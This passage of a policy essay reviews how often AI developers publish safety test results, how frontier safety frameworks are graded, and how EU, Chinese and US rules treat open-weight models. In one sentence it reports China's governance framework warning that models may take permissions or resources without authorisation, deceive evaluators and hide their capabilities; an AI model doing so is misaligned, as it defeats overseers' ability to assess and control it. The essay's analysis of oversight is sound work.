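Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a model after publication, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. These tests help people decide whether to use the model and anticipate what its successor will be like.

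### How often developers publish safety results

V3.2 was not unusual. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and Reuters reported its count in October. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* carries the main figures:

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
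|---|---|---|
| A published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had statements too general to count. SemiAnalysis accepted a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful answers, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not accept a company's claim to have trained or tested a model for safety. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

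The other 22 results came out only after launch, too late for anyone outside to judge the decision when the company made it.

The counting method makes the overall rate look lower than a reader might expect. Arab48 explains that the count covers 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to other sizes and versions. A developer that published six sizes and reported tests only for the largest would score one out of six. Even if each of the 31 results stood for a whole family of six, which is a generous assumption, they would cover 186 releases, or 22%. The count also includes old and weak models whose safety results would interest few people. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their rates, because they name and count versions differently.

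SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in all three areas of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This narrower finding is more worrying because it covers only frontier models, so the gaps in public testing cannot be explained by models being small or outdated.

The report gives no comparable figures for American companies, so it cannot show how much worse the Chinese ones are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but counting every model and size they have released would probably reveal gaps too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a better basis for comparison because it records what each company's tests covered and what tools and baselines they used.

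Chinese institutions test models but publish little that a customer could use. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so a hospital could not find out whether the model it planned to use was among those nine.

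### Grades for safety frameworks

Outsiders usually look for answers to the first and last questions in a developer's published safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, gave each company a percentage on each criterion, supported all 780 scores with quotations and reasons, and combined the scores using weights.

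Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. If one company scores 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 50%, their averages are 37.5% and 25%, but the peer ceiling is 62.5%. Across all the criteria, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median. A company could therefore score much higher by copying what its competitors already do.

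| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

For someone judging a release, these gaps matter most:

- No company scored 25% or more on saying how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition.
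- Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. This matters more for open weights, because other people will combine the model with tools the developer has never seen.
- Many promises were optional. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, and often did not say who had the final decision.
- The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.
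- Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without explaining why. An outsider should keep a dated copy of the framework and compare it with the version in force at the release.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also score whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Nuclear power had decades to develop its practices, so a score of 34% is less damning for an AI company than it would be for a reactor operator. The scores are most useful for finding the promise that a release decision depended on.

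*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy at the time, so outsiders had no policy to grade. Özcan and colleagues also found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no standard that everyone had adopted.

### Which rules are in force

Laws can force a developer to answer some of the seven questions, though not always in public.

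| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Lighter duties for open models unless they pose systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | One way to show compliance with the Act |
| China's registration of technology exports | In force since 16 October 2026 | Developers must register listed technology before sending it abroad |
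| China's additions to its export-control list | Draft | Licences for the largest and highest-ranked models |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | Describes risks but sets no duties tied to capability |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework |
| US defence law on DeepSeek | In force | Removes DeepSeek models from Pentagon systems |

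### The European exemption and its limit

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open models from the first two duties if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence lets people use, change and share the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

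A model with downloadable weights does not necessarily have a free and open-source licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence, for example, requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a regulator could reasonably decide that it is not free and open-source.

The exemption disappears if the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue against the presumption. The recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya states that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt such a model. According to *GPAI models*, an unofficial summary of the Act, the provider must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

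Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a hosted model can end access to it across the EU, but withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, the duty to evaluate before release therefore protects the public far more than the power to withdraw.

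The 10²⁵-operation limit relies on compute, which is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Kimi K3 would exceed it after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than K2 had, but an outsider cannot check whether it did without K3's token count.

Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework. The regulator may therefore see much more than a customer does.

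### China's export controls and safety framework

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned and 26 would need a licence, and that comments were due by 15 November. On 17 November, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft. A duty to register exports took effect at once and lasts until the final list replaces it.

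Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised evaluation.

On 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first limit, and the largest training runs were at about 2 × 10²⁵. Kimi K3 exceeds the second limit. The third is the vaguest because the ministries do not name a ranking. They say it could measure things such as usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model could in theory need a licence because it was unusually safe.

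Open-source publication would get an automatic licence, technology that is already public would be exempt, and API access would not count as an export. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reproduces a commerce ministry statement that describes the automatic licence as "report and export at once". It also relays a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is about as large as K3, on 4 November, so the interim rules evidently did not stop releases above the proposed size limit.

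Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. If licences for weights took as long, Moonshot and Z.ai might not have received one in the 11 or 12 days they left between opening the API and publishing the weights, unless they applied before the launch. Colville expects the government to monitor releases rather than obstruct them, but notes that it could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

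The bans are stricter, because the automatic licences cover only restricted technologies. The bans apply to AI that generates malicious code, evades defences or copies itself with a high success rate. It is uncertain whether they would also apply to a general model with strong hacking skills. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that this may depend partly on whether the technology is mainly for use against sensitive systems. The uncertainty alone gives a developer a reason to remove such skills before release. Ding and Anderson say the recent changes at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot came after the proposal. But Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the proposal, so it had probably begun removing the training data earlier.

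The public cannot judge from an export licence whether a model is safe. The licence depends on size, rank and use, and a developer can obtain one without publishing a test result.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published by the standards committee TC260 on 14 September 2026, comes closer to safety testing. It warns that models may take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. But it does not require developers to run or publish tests when a model reaches a given capability, and China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. This could change. Ding and Anderson report that China's economic planning agency said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs of rules that would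 vary with a model's risk.

### American rules

California's SB 53 is the American rule that most helps outsiders judge a developer's release decision. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, because a framework that says the company "may consider" delaying a dangerous model is almost impossible to break.

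The law uses a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A developer would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that limit with a model of K3's active size. So a company such as OpenAI may have to publish a framework because of its largest closed models, while a smaller open-weight model it releases stays below the limit.

The US government once planned to use the same figure in its 2025 AI Diffusion rule, which would have controlled exports of some model weights, but it rescinded the rule in May of that year. Federal action since then has depended more on a model's country of origin or its users than on its test results. The defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days, and seven senators have asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, according to Lawfare. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, a hosted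 model, but later reversed the restriction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that some parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights but have not asked for a full ban. A ban based on nationality can make sense for military secrecy, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular release was careful, because it treats tested and untested models from the same country alike.

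### The burden on small developers

Many developers of open models fear that outside checks will hurt them more than they hurt large closed companies, partly because the checks have fixed costs. A full set of tests and reviews costing $500,000 would add 10% to a $5 million training budget but only 0.1% to a $500 million one. A start-up also has fewer lawyers to work out which of 23 Chinese technology categories its model belongs to, and outside reviewers may prefer to spend their limited time on the best-known models.

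Reaching the legal limit of 10²⁵ operations would take about seven million hours on a graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $14 million, and reaching the 10²⁶ limit would cost about $140 million. These sums exclude failed runs, salaries and data. A university group is therefore unlikely to use enough compute to lose the European exemption, but a well-funded start-up or a national project could.

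Many useful tests, such as repeated runs of a simulated network attack, are cheap. Expert biology studies and extensive malicious fine-tuning cost far more, and developers of models well behind the open-weight frontier can reasonably skip them. Government institutes could reduce the remaining burden by testing small developers' promising models before release and sharing their own test sets.

The claim that safety checks favour closed companies is stronger, because a closed company can pass with a dangerous model by keeping it on its own servers and filtering customers' requests, while an open-weight developer would have to withhold the same model. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk. A rule would be unfair if it demanded detailed evidence from open-weight developers but accepted a closed company's word. Outsiders can check an open-weight developer's claims by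 running the model themselves, so closed companies should have to disclose at least as much as open-weight developers do.

Supporters of open weights also argue that bad actors will get such models anyway and that good actors need them for defence. Astral Codex Ten reports that Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other organisations have signed a letter in favour of open weights. Several signatories sell access to closed models, so the dispute is not simply between open and closed companies. The supporters' argument is a good one against a general ban but much weaker against asking for test results, because a developer can publish both the weights and the results.

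A small developer could answer all seven questions on a single page. If it has not run a test, it can simply say so, and a customer would learn more from that than from a general assurance that the model is safe.
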